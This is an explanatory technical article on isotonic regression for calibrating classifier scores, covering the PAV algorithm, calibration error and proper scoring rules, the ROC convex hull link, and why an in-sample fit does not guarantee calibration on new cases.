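# Isotonic regression for calibrating classifier scores, and its finite-sample guarantees

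## What does it mean for a classifier's score to be a calibrated probability?

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function to data. Machine learning practitioners use it to turn a classifier's output into probabilities. A binary classifier takes a case, such as an email, a patient or a web advert, and returns a number called a *score*. A higher score means the case is more likely to belong to the positive class, which might be spam, cancer or a click.

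For some purposes the order of the scores is enough. A mail program can list the most suspicious messages first without estimating how likely each is to be spam. But a decision that weighs one kind of error against another needs the probability itself. For example, the ADNEX model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and a common recommendation is to choose the more extensive operation once that risk reaches 10%. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), this threshold means that surgeons accept up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. If only 2% of the tumours given a 10% risk were malignant, operating on them would mean 49 extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour, far more than the nine surgeons accept.

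### Why a score is usually not a probability

Some classifiers' scores are not on a probability scale. A support vector machine, for example, scores each point by its signed distance from the boundary between the two classes (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021, *Classifier Calibration*). Other classifiers return numbers between 0 and 1, which look like probabilities, but Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, call that reading unfounded without strong assumptions about the data.

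The distortions depend on how the classifier works. *Probability calibration*, a page in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, describes two opposite ones. Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class, so it counts evidence twice when two features carry the same information, which pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so it can return 0 only if every tree returns 0. Errors near 0 can therefore only push the average up, and errors near 1 can only push it down, which makes extreme outputs rare.

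Neural networks can also be miscalibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small, old image classifier with a 110-layer one. The old network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by making the outputs more extreme.

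Sometimes the training data cause miscalibration. Engineers who build click models often discard most of the non-clicks before training to save computation. If they keep one non-click in ten, an advert that gets one click for every ten non-clicks appears to have a 50% chance of being clicked.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

The usual example of calibration is weather forecasting. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. This can only be judged over many days, because a single dry day is consistent with an 80% forecast. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 in which the meteorologist Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, which is about right. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts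 between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low, though 15 days is not many.

In symbols, let X be a case, Y its label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and f(X) the probability issued for it. Then f is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left side is the average label, and hence the share of positives, among all cases that receive the same probability. When probabilities are calibrated, the best decision threshold depends only on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. If a false positive is four times as bad, the best threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and if that ratio changes, only the threshold has to change.

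A predictor that returns each case's true probability is calibrated, but, as *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes, a calibrated predictor need not return true probabilities. For example, if patients with true risks of 5% and 15% are equally common, the equation still holds when they all receive a score of 10%. A predictor can even ignore X and be calibrated by always returning the base rate, the overall share of positives. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

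That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to rank positives above negatives. The standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for a classifier with no ability to rank and 1 for a perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91 on the 894 patients that Van Calster and colleagues analysed. They observe that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although every woman would appear to have a risk of 1% or less. So a model can rank well with terrible calibration, the reverse of the forecaster in the rainy town.

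Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, is a separate property. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports on models that answer multiple-choice questions and state how confident they are. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the questions in a science benchmark correctly, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.509.

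### Fitting a map after training

*Post-hoc calibration* corrects a classifier's probabilities without changing the classifier. The trained classifier scores a separate set of n labelled examples, the *calibration set*, and a calibration method uses the n pairs of score and label to fit a map from scores to probabilities. Applying this map to the classifier's score for a new case gives a probability. The calibration set must be separate from the training set because a classifier does better on the examples it trained on than on new ones. According to the scikit-learn guide, a map fitted to the training examples would produce probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

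*Merge Hulls Without Copying Vertices* (2026), a paper on fast isotonic regression, applies this procedure to a click model using 45.8 million advert displays over seven days. It trains the classifier on the first five days, with nine-tenths of the non-clicks removed, calibrates it on the sixth, and tests the result on the seventh.

Calibration methods differ in which maps from scores to probabilities they allow. *Platt scaling*, which John Platt devised for support vector machines, fits an S-shaped logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(As + B)), where s is the score and A and B are estimated from the data. Fitting two parameters takes few examples, but the true relation between score and probability may have another shape. Silva Filho and colleagues note that an overconfident classifier often needs a curve bent the opposite way, and that applying a logistic map to already calibrated probabilities makes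 them worse.

*Temperature scaling* divides a neural network's logits, the unbounded numbers from which the network computes its probabilities, by a single parameter, T. A value above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a value below 1 makes them less equal. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With two classes, this also means that no value of T can move a probability from one side of one half to the other.

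*Histogram binning* divides the range of scores into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of cases, and replaces each score with the share of positives among the calibration cases in its bin. It does not assume a particular curve relating scores to probabilities.

*Isotonic regression* also assigns each range of scores the share of positives in it, but the labels help determine where one range ends and the next begins. It fits the non-decreasing function of the score with the smallest squared error on the calibration set, using the pool adjacent violators (PAV) algorithm. The user does not have to choose a curve or a number of bins. The only restriction is that a higher score never receives a lower probability.

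### Measuring the error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between the issued probability and the true rate of positives among cases with that probability:

ECE = E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

Suppose a classifier issues only three probabilities, and for illustration take the shares observed among 100 cases as the true rates.

| Probability issued | Cases | Positives | Share of positives | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
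|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.07. Most classifiers produce so many different scores that hardly any two cases share one, so analysts group neighbouring scores into bins before computing the same sum. Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues found an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 for most of their uncalibrated networks. Isotonic regression reduced the click model's ECE from 0.41 to 0.0015. Among the small language models, Gemma3-1B started with an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.262, because the model was right far less than half the time and its scaled confidence could not fall below one half. Platt scaling, whose second parameter removes that limit, reduced the ECE to 0.030.

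An ECE of zero doesn't prove that a classifier is useful, since the base-rate forecaster has one too, so analysts also report a measure that rewards discrimination. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the issued probability and y the label, and lower is better. The three-value classifier in the table scores 0.170, while always issuing the base rate, 0.37, would score 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.233. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses this base-rate score as its reference. Relative to it, the three-value classifier is 27% better, despite its worse ECE. *Log loss* averages −log of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly, and a probability of exactly 0 for a case that turns out positive makes the loss infinite.

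Both are *strictly proper scoring rules*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper scoring rule as a penalty whose expected value is smallest when the forecast equals the true probability; it is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected penalty is

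q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and the forecaster controls only the first term, which vanishes at p = q. The second term is the randomness of the event itself.

A Brier score alone is therefore a poor guide to calibration. Replacing 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the table with the observed shares removes all the miscalibration but only lowers the Brier score from 0.170 to 0.165. According to the scikit-learn guide, a classifier can have a lower Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated, if it discriminates much better.

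### What kind of guarantee?

All these quantities concern new cases, but the map comes from a limited calibration set. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual assumption is *independent draws*, meaning that the calibration cases and the new cases all come from the same source and no case influences another. The click model satisfies this only to the extent that the seventh day's traffic resembles the sixth's. A guarantee is *distribution-free* if it needs no further assumption, so it holds for any distribution of scores and any relationship between the score and the chance of a positive.

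A *finite-sample* guarantee bounds the error at a given sample size n, with a stated probability. An *asymptotic* guarantee describes only what happens as n grows without limit. For example, the observed share of positives approaches the true base rate as n grows, but this asymptotic guarantee doesn't bound the error at any particular n. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with 1,000 independent cases, the observed share lies within 0.043 of the true rate with probability at least 95%, whatever that rate is.

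Isotonic regression has a reputation for lacking guarantees of this second sort. Nyberg and Klami (2021), in *Reliably Calibrated Isotonic Regression*, wrote that its probabilities are calibrated only for the data used to fit them and that the algorithm "provides no guarantees on the true value". *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) also describes it as calibrated only on the calibration set, and calls this insufficient for most practical purposes. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) lists asymptotic results for isotonic calibration and contrasts them with the distribution-free guarantees that Gupta and Ramdas (2021) proved for histogram binning in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*. *ConformalGuard* (2026) discusses a narrower guarantee, a finite-sample limit on the false positive rate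 at a chosen threshold, which isotonic regression also does not provide.

Whether isotonic regression has a finite-sample guarantee depends on which error the guarantee must cover. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, proved a finite-sample bound on its Cutoff Calibration Error, the largest net error over any interval of issued probabilities, weighted by how often probabilities fall in that interval. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, proved a distribution-free bound on its ECE, to their knowledge the first useful one. Neither bound limits the false-positive rate at a threshold or the error of each individual probability, which Nyberg and Klami wanted to limit.

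## How does isotonic regression turn scores into probabilities?

To fit isotonic regression, sort the n calibration cases from the lowest score to the highest. Let yᵢ be the label of the i-th case, 1 or 0, and θᵢ the probability that the fit assigns to it. The fit is the solution of this problem:

minimize (θ₁ − y₁)² + (θ₂ − y₂)² + … + (θₙ − yₙ)², subject to θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θₙ.

Without the constraint, the best choice would be θᵢ = yᵢ, which copies the labels. The constraint rules this out whenever a positive case scores lower than a negative one, because the positive case can't have the higher probability. The fit instead gives both cases values between 0 and 1.

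The fit depends only on the order of the scores, because their values don't appear in the sum. Doubling every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, therefore leaves the fitted probabilities unchanged. This is why isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the true probabilities, as the scikit-learn guide points out. It can't repair a bad ranking. If a classifier scores every positive below every negative, the best non-decreasing fit gives all cases the base rate. When every positive scores above every negative, the labels are already in order and the fit consists only of zeros and ones.

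### The PAV algorithm

The PAV algorithm solves this problem by averaging labels that are out of order. Each case starts as its own block, with the case's label as the block's value. The algorithm goes through the cases from left to right. Whenever a block has a lower value than the block to its left, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the average label of all its cases. That average may be lower than the value of the next block to the left, so the algorithm keeps merging leftward until the order is right, and then moves on to the next case.

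Here is the whole procedure for ten cases. Each row after the labels shows the values following one merge.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 3–4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
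| Merge 6 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three labels are in order. Case 4 is negative and follows a positive, so the algorithm merges cases 3 and 4, with value 1/2. Case 5 is also negative, so it merges with them. The new value is the average weighted by block size, (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 0)/3 = 1/3. This is above the 0 of case 2, so the block doesn't need to merge with case 2. Case 7 is negative and follows the positive case 6, so these two merge, with value 1/2. The last three cases are all positive and keep the value 1.

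In this example, a merge never forces another merge with the block to its left. That would happen if case 2 were positive. Merging cases 3 and 4 would give an average of 1/2, which is lower than case 2's value of 1, so case 2 would have to join them, for an average of 2/3. Adding case 5 would lower the average to 1/2.

The result has four blocks, with 0 positives out of 2, 1 out of 3, 1 out of 2 and 3 out of 3. Each block's value is its share of positives, because the average minimizes the total squared distance to the labels, and the average of zeros and ones is the share of ones. The fitted probabilities therefore add up to the number of positives, here 5, and the ECE on the calibration set is zero, although this does not carry over to new cases.

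Histogram binning with five bins of two cases each would assign the bins probabilities of 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. These values also happen to be non-decreasing, but their sum of squared errors is 1.5, compared with 1.17 for the isotonic fit and 1.63 for the raw scores read as probabilities.

Two neighbouring blocks should be merged when their average labels, a and b, are in the wrong order, with a > b. Any solution that gives the blocks values u and v with u < v can be improved. If u is below a, raising u slightly brings it closer to a and reduces the squared error. Otherwise, v > u ≥ a > b, so lowering v slightly reduces the error. The best solution therefore gives both blocks the same value, which is the average of all their labels.

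This argument assumes that each block has a single value. Brümmer and du Preez (2013) complete the proof in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*. They show that, at every stage, no other non-decreasing set of values within a block does better than the block's average. This is trivially true for a block containing a single case, and they prove that it remains true when two violators are merged. Once the block values are in order, the best solutions for the separate blocks together form the best solution for the whole set. Their version of the algorithm may merge violators in any order, and it always ends with the same fit because the problem has only one solution.

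Once the cases are sorted, the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to n. Each comparison of two blocks leads either to a merge or to the next case. Each merge reduces the number of blocks by one, so there are at most n − 1 merges and fewer than 2n comparisons. Sorting takes longer, on the order of n log n steps.

Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955) used PAV in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information* to estimate several success probabilities whose order they knew in advance, given a number of trials for each. The procedure replaces two success rates that are out of order with the success rate of the combined trials, and repeats this until the order is right. They proved that it gives the maximum likelihood estimates, which are the probabilities that make the observed results most likely. Calibrating a classifier is the same problem with a single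 trial at each score. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002) applied the method to classifiers in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*. PAV handles two classes; for more than two, scikit-learn fits a separate map for each class.

### A formula and a picture for the same fit

There is also a formula that gives each fitted probability directly, which Brümmer and du Preez take from the 1955 paper. Let A(i, j) be the average label of cases i to j. Then the fitted probability of case t is

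θₜ = max over i ≤ t of [ min over j ≥ t of A(i, j) ].

To use it, pick a starting case i at or before case t. Among all runs that start at i and reach at least as far as t, find the one with the lowest average. Do this for every possible i and take the highest of the results. For case 4 in the example, with score 0.33, there are four possible starting cases:

| Run starts at | Run with the lowest average | Its average |
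|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Cases 1–5 | 1/5 |
| Case 2 | Cases 2–5 | 1/4 |
| Case 3 | Cases 3–5 | 1/3 |
| Case 4 | Case 4 alone | 0 |

The highest of these is 1/3, which matches PAV's result. For case 7, the seven starting cases give 2/7, 1/3, 2/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 0. The highest is 1/2, which also matches PAV's result. Taking the minimum and the maximum in the other order gives the same answer.

The formula gives the value of the block containing t. If the first few cases of a block had a lower average than the whole block, splitting the block there would reduce the error without breaking the order. So the beginning of a block never has a lower average than the whole block, and for the same reason the end never has a higher one. A run that starts at the first case of t's block therefore has an average of at least the block's value wherever it stops, because later blocks have higher values,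 and exactly that value if it stops at the end of the block. A run that starts anywhere else and stops at the end of the block has an average no higher than the block's value. The lowest average from each starting point is therefore at most the block's value, and the maximum of these over all starting points equals it.

For computation PAV is the better choice. Applied directly, the formula compares 28 runs for case 4 alone.

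A graph with the number of cases so far on the horizontal axis and the number of positives so far on the vertical axis shows the whole fit. In the example, the points start at (0, 0), stay at height 0 until case 2, rise to 1 at case 3, and end at (10, 5). A string pulled tight underneath these points from the first to the last would bend at (2, 0), (5, 1) and (7, 2), and pass below the points for cases 3, 4 and 6. The slopes of its four straight pieces, 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, are the fitted probabilities.

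The string's path is called the greatest convex minorant, the highest convex curve that never rises above the points. Its slope never decreases from left to right, and neither do the fitted probabilities. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2024) describes PAV as building this curve step by step. Where the slope decreases from one piece to the next, a merge replaces both pieces with one straight piece between their outer ends.

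### New scores and tied scores

The least-squares problem determines the probabilities only at the scores in the calibration set, and a new case will usually have some other score. If that score lies inside a block, say at 0.30, it gets the block's probability, because the scores on either side have the same fitted probability and the map cannot decrease. If it lies between two blocks, the fit does not determine its probability. Lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a machine learning group in Munich, mention two ways to assign one, a piecewise constant function and linear interpolation.

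With a piecewise constant function, the map remains a step function and a new case receives the probability of a neighbouring block, for instance the nearest one. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from the last score of one block to the first score of the next. scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression*, the library's standard implementation, uses interpolation. The two rules can differ considerably:

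| New score | Nearest block | Linear interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 (clipped) |
| 0.30 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.45 | 1/3 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 1 (clipped) |

The first and last rows concern scores outside the range of the calibration set, where there is nothing to interpolate between. *Clipping* treats such a score as if it were the nearest calibration score. By default, scikit-learn's isotonic regression class returns "not a number" for these scores, but it has options to clip them or raise an error. The library's tool for calibrating classifiers switches clipping on.

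Interpolation keeps the fitted probabilities of the calibration cases the same but changes what a probability means for a new case. A step function fitted to the ten cases can output only 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, each of which is an observed share of positives. The interpolated map can output any value from 0 to 1. It gives a score of 0.70 a probability of 0.83, which lies between the values of two blocks, and no block of calibration cases had that share of positives. Among new cases, some probabilities recur because many scores fall in the same block, while others are spread continuously between the block values. A theorem about the step function does not automatically hold for the interpolated map.

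Interpolation also makes the predicted probabilities depend on the spacing of the scores, which does not affect the fit. In the example, the three sloping pieces cover 0.34 of the 0.88 between the lowest and highest scores, so if new scores were spread evenly over that range, 39% of them would receive an interpolated value. In a large calibration set, neighbouring scores are usually much closer together, so the sloping pieces are narrower.

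Tied calibration scores are common with some classifiers. A decision tree, for example, gives the same score to every case in a leaf. Tied cases must get equal probabilities because the map depends only on the score. The scikit-learn implementation (*sklearn/isotonic.py*) therefore merges them into one point before running PAV. The point's value is the average label of the tied cases, and its weight is the number of tied cases.

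Suppose, for example, that case 8 had the same score as case 7. Case 7 has label 0 and case 8 has label 1, so together they form a point with value 1/2 and weight 2. Case 6 has label 1, which is higher than 1/2, so PAV merges it with this point and gives all three cases a probability of 2/3. If the program had instead kept the tied cases separate and sorted the negative one first, PAV would have given case 7 a probability of 1/2 and case 8 a probability of 1, despite their identical scores. *Isotone Optimization in R*, by de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, presents a general version of PAV that supports several other rules for ties, along with case weights and objectives other than squared error.

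### One fit for every proper scoring rule

Isotonic regression would produce the same fit if it minimized log loss instead of squared error. On the calibration set, the isotonic fit has the lowest Brier score of any non-decreasing map, and also the lowest log loss and the lowest value of every other proper scoring rule in a very broad family. Brümmer and du Preez proved this for the whole family. The 1955 paper had in effect covered log loss, and later authors had covered convex rules, but some proper scoring rules are not convex.

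Their proof builds every rule out of decision thresholds. Consider someone who acts whenever the probability p is at least c. A positive case with p below c is a miss, and a negative case with p above c is a false alarm. Let a miss cost 1/c and a false alarm 1/(1 − c), which are the relative costs that make c the best threshold. A scoring rule averages these costs over all thresholds, with some weight w(c) on each:

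- cost of a positive case = ∫ from p to 1 of w(c)/c dc
- cost of a negative case = ∫ from 0 to p of w(c)/(1 − c) dc

Equal weight on all thresholds gives log loss, since the first integral is then −log p. The weight 6c(1 − c) gives three times the Brier score. Putting all weight on a single threshold c gives the loss from decisions made at that threshold. The earlier proofs left out this kind of rule because its loss jumps when p crosses c.

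Now take a group of cases of which a share r is positive, and change their common probability from p to q. The average cost changes by

∫ from p to q of (c − r) · w(c) / (c(1 − c)) dc.

Only the factor c − r can be negative. If p and q are both below r, raising the probability therefore never increases the cost, and if both are above r, lowering it never does. Moving towards the share of positives thus never increases the cost, whatever the weights. The argument for merging relies on this same property of squared error, so the same merges are optimal for every rule in the family. Under a rule that ignores some thresholds, other maps may do equally well, but none can do better.

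In the example, the isotonic fit reduces the average log loss from 0.49 for the raw scores to 0.33. It can also improve decisions. Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and a miss a penalty of 1.5, so that the best threshold is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. Acting on raw scores of at least 0.4 selects cases 5 to 10, which causes two false alarms and one miss, for a total penalty of 3.5. The isotonic probabilities reach 0.4 only from case 6 onwards, which avoids one false alarm and lowers the total to 2.5. No other cut-off on these scores gives a lower total. For any other ratio of penalties, applying the matching threshold to the same isotonic probabilities also gives the lowest total, without refitting the map.

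Brümmer and du Preez extend the result to cases where the base rate of the calibration set is wrong for the application. Suppose the ten cases came from a set in which someone had kept only one negative in ten. To correct for this, each negative should count ten times. The blocks stay the same because the weighting preserves the order of all shares of positives. Only the values change, from 1/3 to 1/21 for the block with one positive and two negatives, and from 1/2 to 1/11 for the block with one of each.

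The *likelihood ratio* of a block does not depend on the base rate. It is the share of all positives that fall in the block divided by the share of all negatives that do. For the block from 0.20 to 0.41, this is 1/5 divided by 2/5, or 1/2. Brümmer and du Preez work on speaker recognition, which courts may use as evidence. In court, a likelihood ratio lets an expert report how strongly a recording supports the claim that the suspect is speaking, without first assuming how probable that claim is.

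These optimality results apply to the labels PAV was fitted to. Brümmer and du Preez therefore use PAV mainly as a benchmark. They calibrate their own systems with smooth parametric curves, then fit PAV to the test labels to see how well the best possible increasing map would have done. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) takes the same approach with data from a 2012 speaker recognition evaluation. Its reference line comes from PAV fitted to the evaluation's true labels. According to the paper, PAV fitted to separate development data would no longer be optimal on the evaluation data.

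### What happens to the ranking

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it can create ties. Cases 3, 4 and 5 had different scores and now all have a probability of 1/3. The ROC curve shows how ties affect the AUROC, which is the area under that curve. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of positives at or above the threshold on the vertical axis and the share of negatives at or above it on the horizontal axis. A good classifier's curve rises steeply towards the top left corner.

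With the raw scores, lowering the threshold past the three highest cases, all positive, moves the ROC curve straight up from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6). Case 7 is negative and moves it right to (0.2, 0.6), case 6 is positive and moves it up to (0.2, 0.8), and so on to (1, 1). The curve has a dent wherever a negative case ranks just above a positive one. The isotonic fit gives cases 6 and 7 the same probability, so no threshold can separate them, and the curve runs straight from (0, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.8). It also runs straight from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.6, 1), because cases 3, 4 and 5 form one block. These lines pass above the dents, so the AUROC increases from 0.84 to 0.90.

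The new curve is the upper edge of the *convex hull* of the old one, the smallest convex shape that contains it. *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) reported that calibrating with PAV is equivalent to using this hull, a calibration method that had developed separately. Berta and colleagues credit that paper with noting the link and believe their own formal proof of it is the first.

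Their proof uses the graph of cumulative counts, where each point gives the number of cases and the number of positives up to some score. Subtracting the positives from the cases gives the number of negatives, and dividing each count by its class total gives the shares of negatives and positives at or below that score. The shares above it are the coordinates of a point on the ROC curve. For example, at (5, 1), 4 of the 5 negatives and 1 of the 5 positives lie at or below case 5. That leaves 1/5 of the negatives and 4/5 of the positives above it, which is the ROC point (0.2, 0.8). This conversion keeps straight lines straight, so the tight string under the cumulative counts becomes the hull over the ROC curve. The slope of each piece of the hull is the likelihood ratio of the corresponding block.

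Isotonic regression therefore can't lower the AUROC on the calibration set, but it can on new cases, because it gives every score in a block the same probability. If the true chance of a positive rises from 20% at a score of 0.20 to 45% at 0.41, the raw score still distinguishes these cases, but the fitted probability is 1/3 for both. The scikit-learn guide describes such ties as within the uncertainty of the model's predictions, but advises anyone who needs to keep the ranking exactly to use Platt scaling, whose curve is strictly increasing. Brümmer and du Preez's simpler remedy is to add a tiny amount that strictly increases with the score to the isotonic fit. This restores the original order inside each block and can keep the probabilities as close to the fitted ones as the user likes.

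## Why does a perfect fit on the calibration data not carry over to new cases?

On the calibration set, isotonic regression always has an ECE of exactly zero. To see why, write the ECE as a sum over blocks, as Rossellini and colleagues do. Let Pⱼ be the share of cases whose scores fall in block j, vⱼ the probability that the map issues there, and μⱼ the rate of positives among those cases. Then

ECE = P₁|v₁ − μ₁| + P₂|v₂ − μ₂| + …

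On the calibration set, μⱼ is the share of positives in block j. The PAV algorithm sets vⱼ to this share, so every term is zero. For new cases, μⱼ is the true rate of positives in the block's range of scores, and vⱼ is only an estimate of it.

Zero calibration error on the calibration data is no evidence of quality, because any method that averages labels within groups achieves it. According to *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, a map has zero in-sample error exactly when it sorts the cases into groups and gives each group its average label. Histogram binning and regression trees do this. So does a lookup table that memorises the calibration labels, since every case it gives a 1 is positive and every case it gives a 0 is negative.

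Even if the labels are shuffled at random, so that the scores contain no information about them, the PAV algorithm still returns a non-decreasing step function with an in-sample ECE of zero. That function usually has few constant blocks. Rossellini and colleagues cite a 1954 theorem by Sparre Andersen which implies that, without signal, the expected number of blocks grows only like log n. For 1,000 cases, the expected number is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. The order constraint therefore averages away much of the noise, but some remains in the fitted probabilities.

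### The labels determine both the blocks and their values

In the ten-case example, the fit gave probabilities of 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Suppose case 8, with score 0.74, had been negative instead of positive. Cases 6 to 8 would then average 1/3, the same as cases 3 to 5, so cases 3 to 8 would form a single block. A new case with a score of 0.55 would receive 1/3 instead of 1/2, even though the changed label belongs to a case with a much higher score. In histogram binning with two cases per bin, the same change would affect only the bin containing cases 7 and 8.

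An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the share of positives in a group assumes that the analyst chooses the group first and then observes independent labels, so that the number of positives follows a binomial distribution. Isotonic regression violates this assumption because it uses the labels to choose its blocks. For example, when the labels of two calibration cases are fair coin flips, the fit puts the cases in separate blocks only if the lower-scoring one is negative and the higher-scoring one is positive. So whenever the higher-scoring case has a block to itself, its label is certain to be positive. An ordinary interval for a block may still contain the true rate, but the binomial calculation no longer justifies the 95% figure.

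Bins chosen without looking at the labels avoid the problem. Gupta and colleagues split the calibration set, using one part to set the bins and the other to estimate the share of positives in each. Gupta and Ramdas later showed that histogram binning doesn't need the split and can use the same cases for both steps. Its bin edges are calibration scores. Given the two scores at the edges of a bin, the cases between them behave like independent draws from the part of the population with scores in that range, as they would if the bin had been fixed in advance. This argument requires edges that depend only on the scores, so it does not extend to isotonic regression, whose edges also depend on the labels.

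The order constraint limits overfitting. Berta and colleagues calibrated a logistic regression on a forest-cover data set with isotonic regression and, separately, with a method that keeps splitting the scores into smaller bins regardless of order. The unconstrained method overfitted once its bins became too fine, whereas the isotonic fit stopped adding blocks at about the point where log loss on the test set was lowest. In this experiment they smoothed the block averages, which keeps the test loss finite. Ordinary isotonic regression does not smooth them, and the difference matters most at the two ends of the score range.

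### What happens at the ends

Assume for now that no two cases have the same score. The formula from the previous section gives the highest-scoring case a fitted probability equal to the highest average label among all runs of cases that end with it. This is 1 if the case is positive, because the case alone is such a run, and below 1 if it is negative, because every such run then contains a negative. The cases fitted at 1 are therefore the positives that score above every negative, and likewise the cases fitted at 0 are the negatives that score below every positive.

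Suppose that the true rate is 0.9 throughout the top tenth of the scores. In 90% of calibration sets, the top case is positive and the fit assigns it a probability of 1. When this happens, the run of positives at the top has a mean length of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 cases. With n = 1,000, the fit then assigns a probability of 1 to about 1% of new cases, although only 90% of them are positive. This adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the ECE.

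In a fixed bin containing the ten highest scores, the share of positives would average 0.9, and it would be 1 only if all ten cases were positive, which happens in 35% of calibration sets. With isotonic regression, the top value averages about 0.99. It is 1 in 90% of calibration sets, and in the rest it is at least the share of positives in the whole top tenth.

The same calculation works for other rates, provided the rate is roughly constant over the run:

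| True rate near the top | Chance that the fit issues a 1 | Mean run when it does | Share of new cases at n = 1,000 | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 cases | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10 cases | 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 100 cases | 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The last column is constant because, for a true rate q, the run has a mean length of 1/(1 − q) cases and the gap is 1 − q. Their product is 1, and dividing by n gives 1/n. More data therefore reduces the effect on the ECE, but it doesn't make the fit less likely to output a probability of 1.

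Babii and Kumar (2019), in *Isotonic Regression Discontinuity Designs*, prove a general version of this. They study a method in economics that estimates how much an outcome jumps at a cutoff, which requires the value of the fit right at the end of the data. They show that the error there does not vanish as n grows. The fitted value at the bottom is the lowest of the running averages that start from the first case, and for large n it is almost certainly too low, while the value at the top is too high. The problem is limited to the area near the ends. For scores spread between 0 and 1 and a smoothly rising true rate, the error shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/3) at a distance of about n^(−1/3) inside the range, which is 0.1 for 1,000 cases. In data on US House elections, the uncorrected fits understate the jump at the cutoff, so Babii and Kumar treat their estimate of 6.6% for the advantage of incumbency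 as a lower bound.

Statisticians call this the "spiking" problem, a name that *Bayesian non-parametric ordinal regression under a monotonicity constraint* (2020) attributes to Wu and colleagues. It also occurs when the outcome is an amount instead of a yes-or-no label. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which covers insurance premiums, notes that if the policy with the lowest premium also has the smallest claim, the fit returns that claim without averaging it with any other. It recommends merging the smallest bins together, and the largest bins together.

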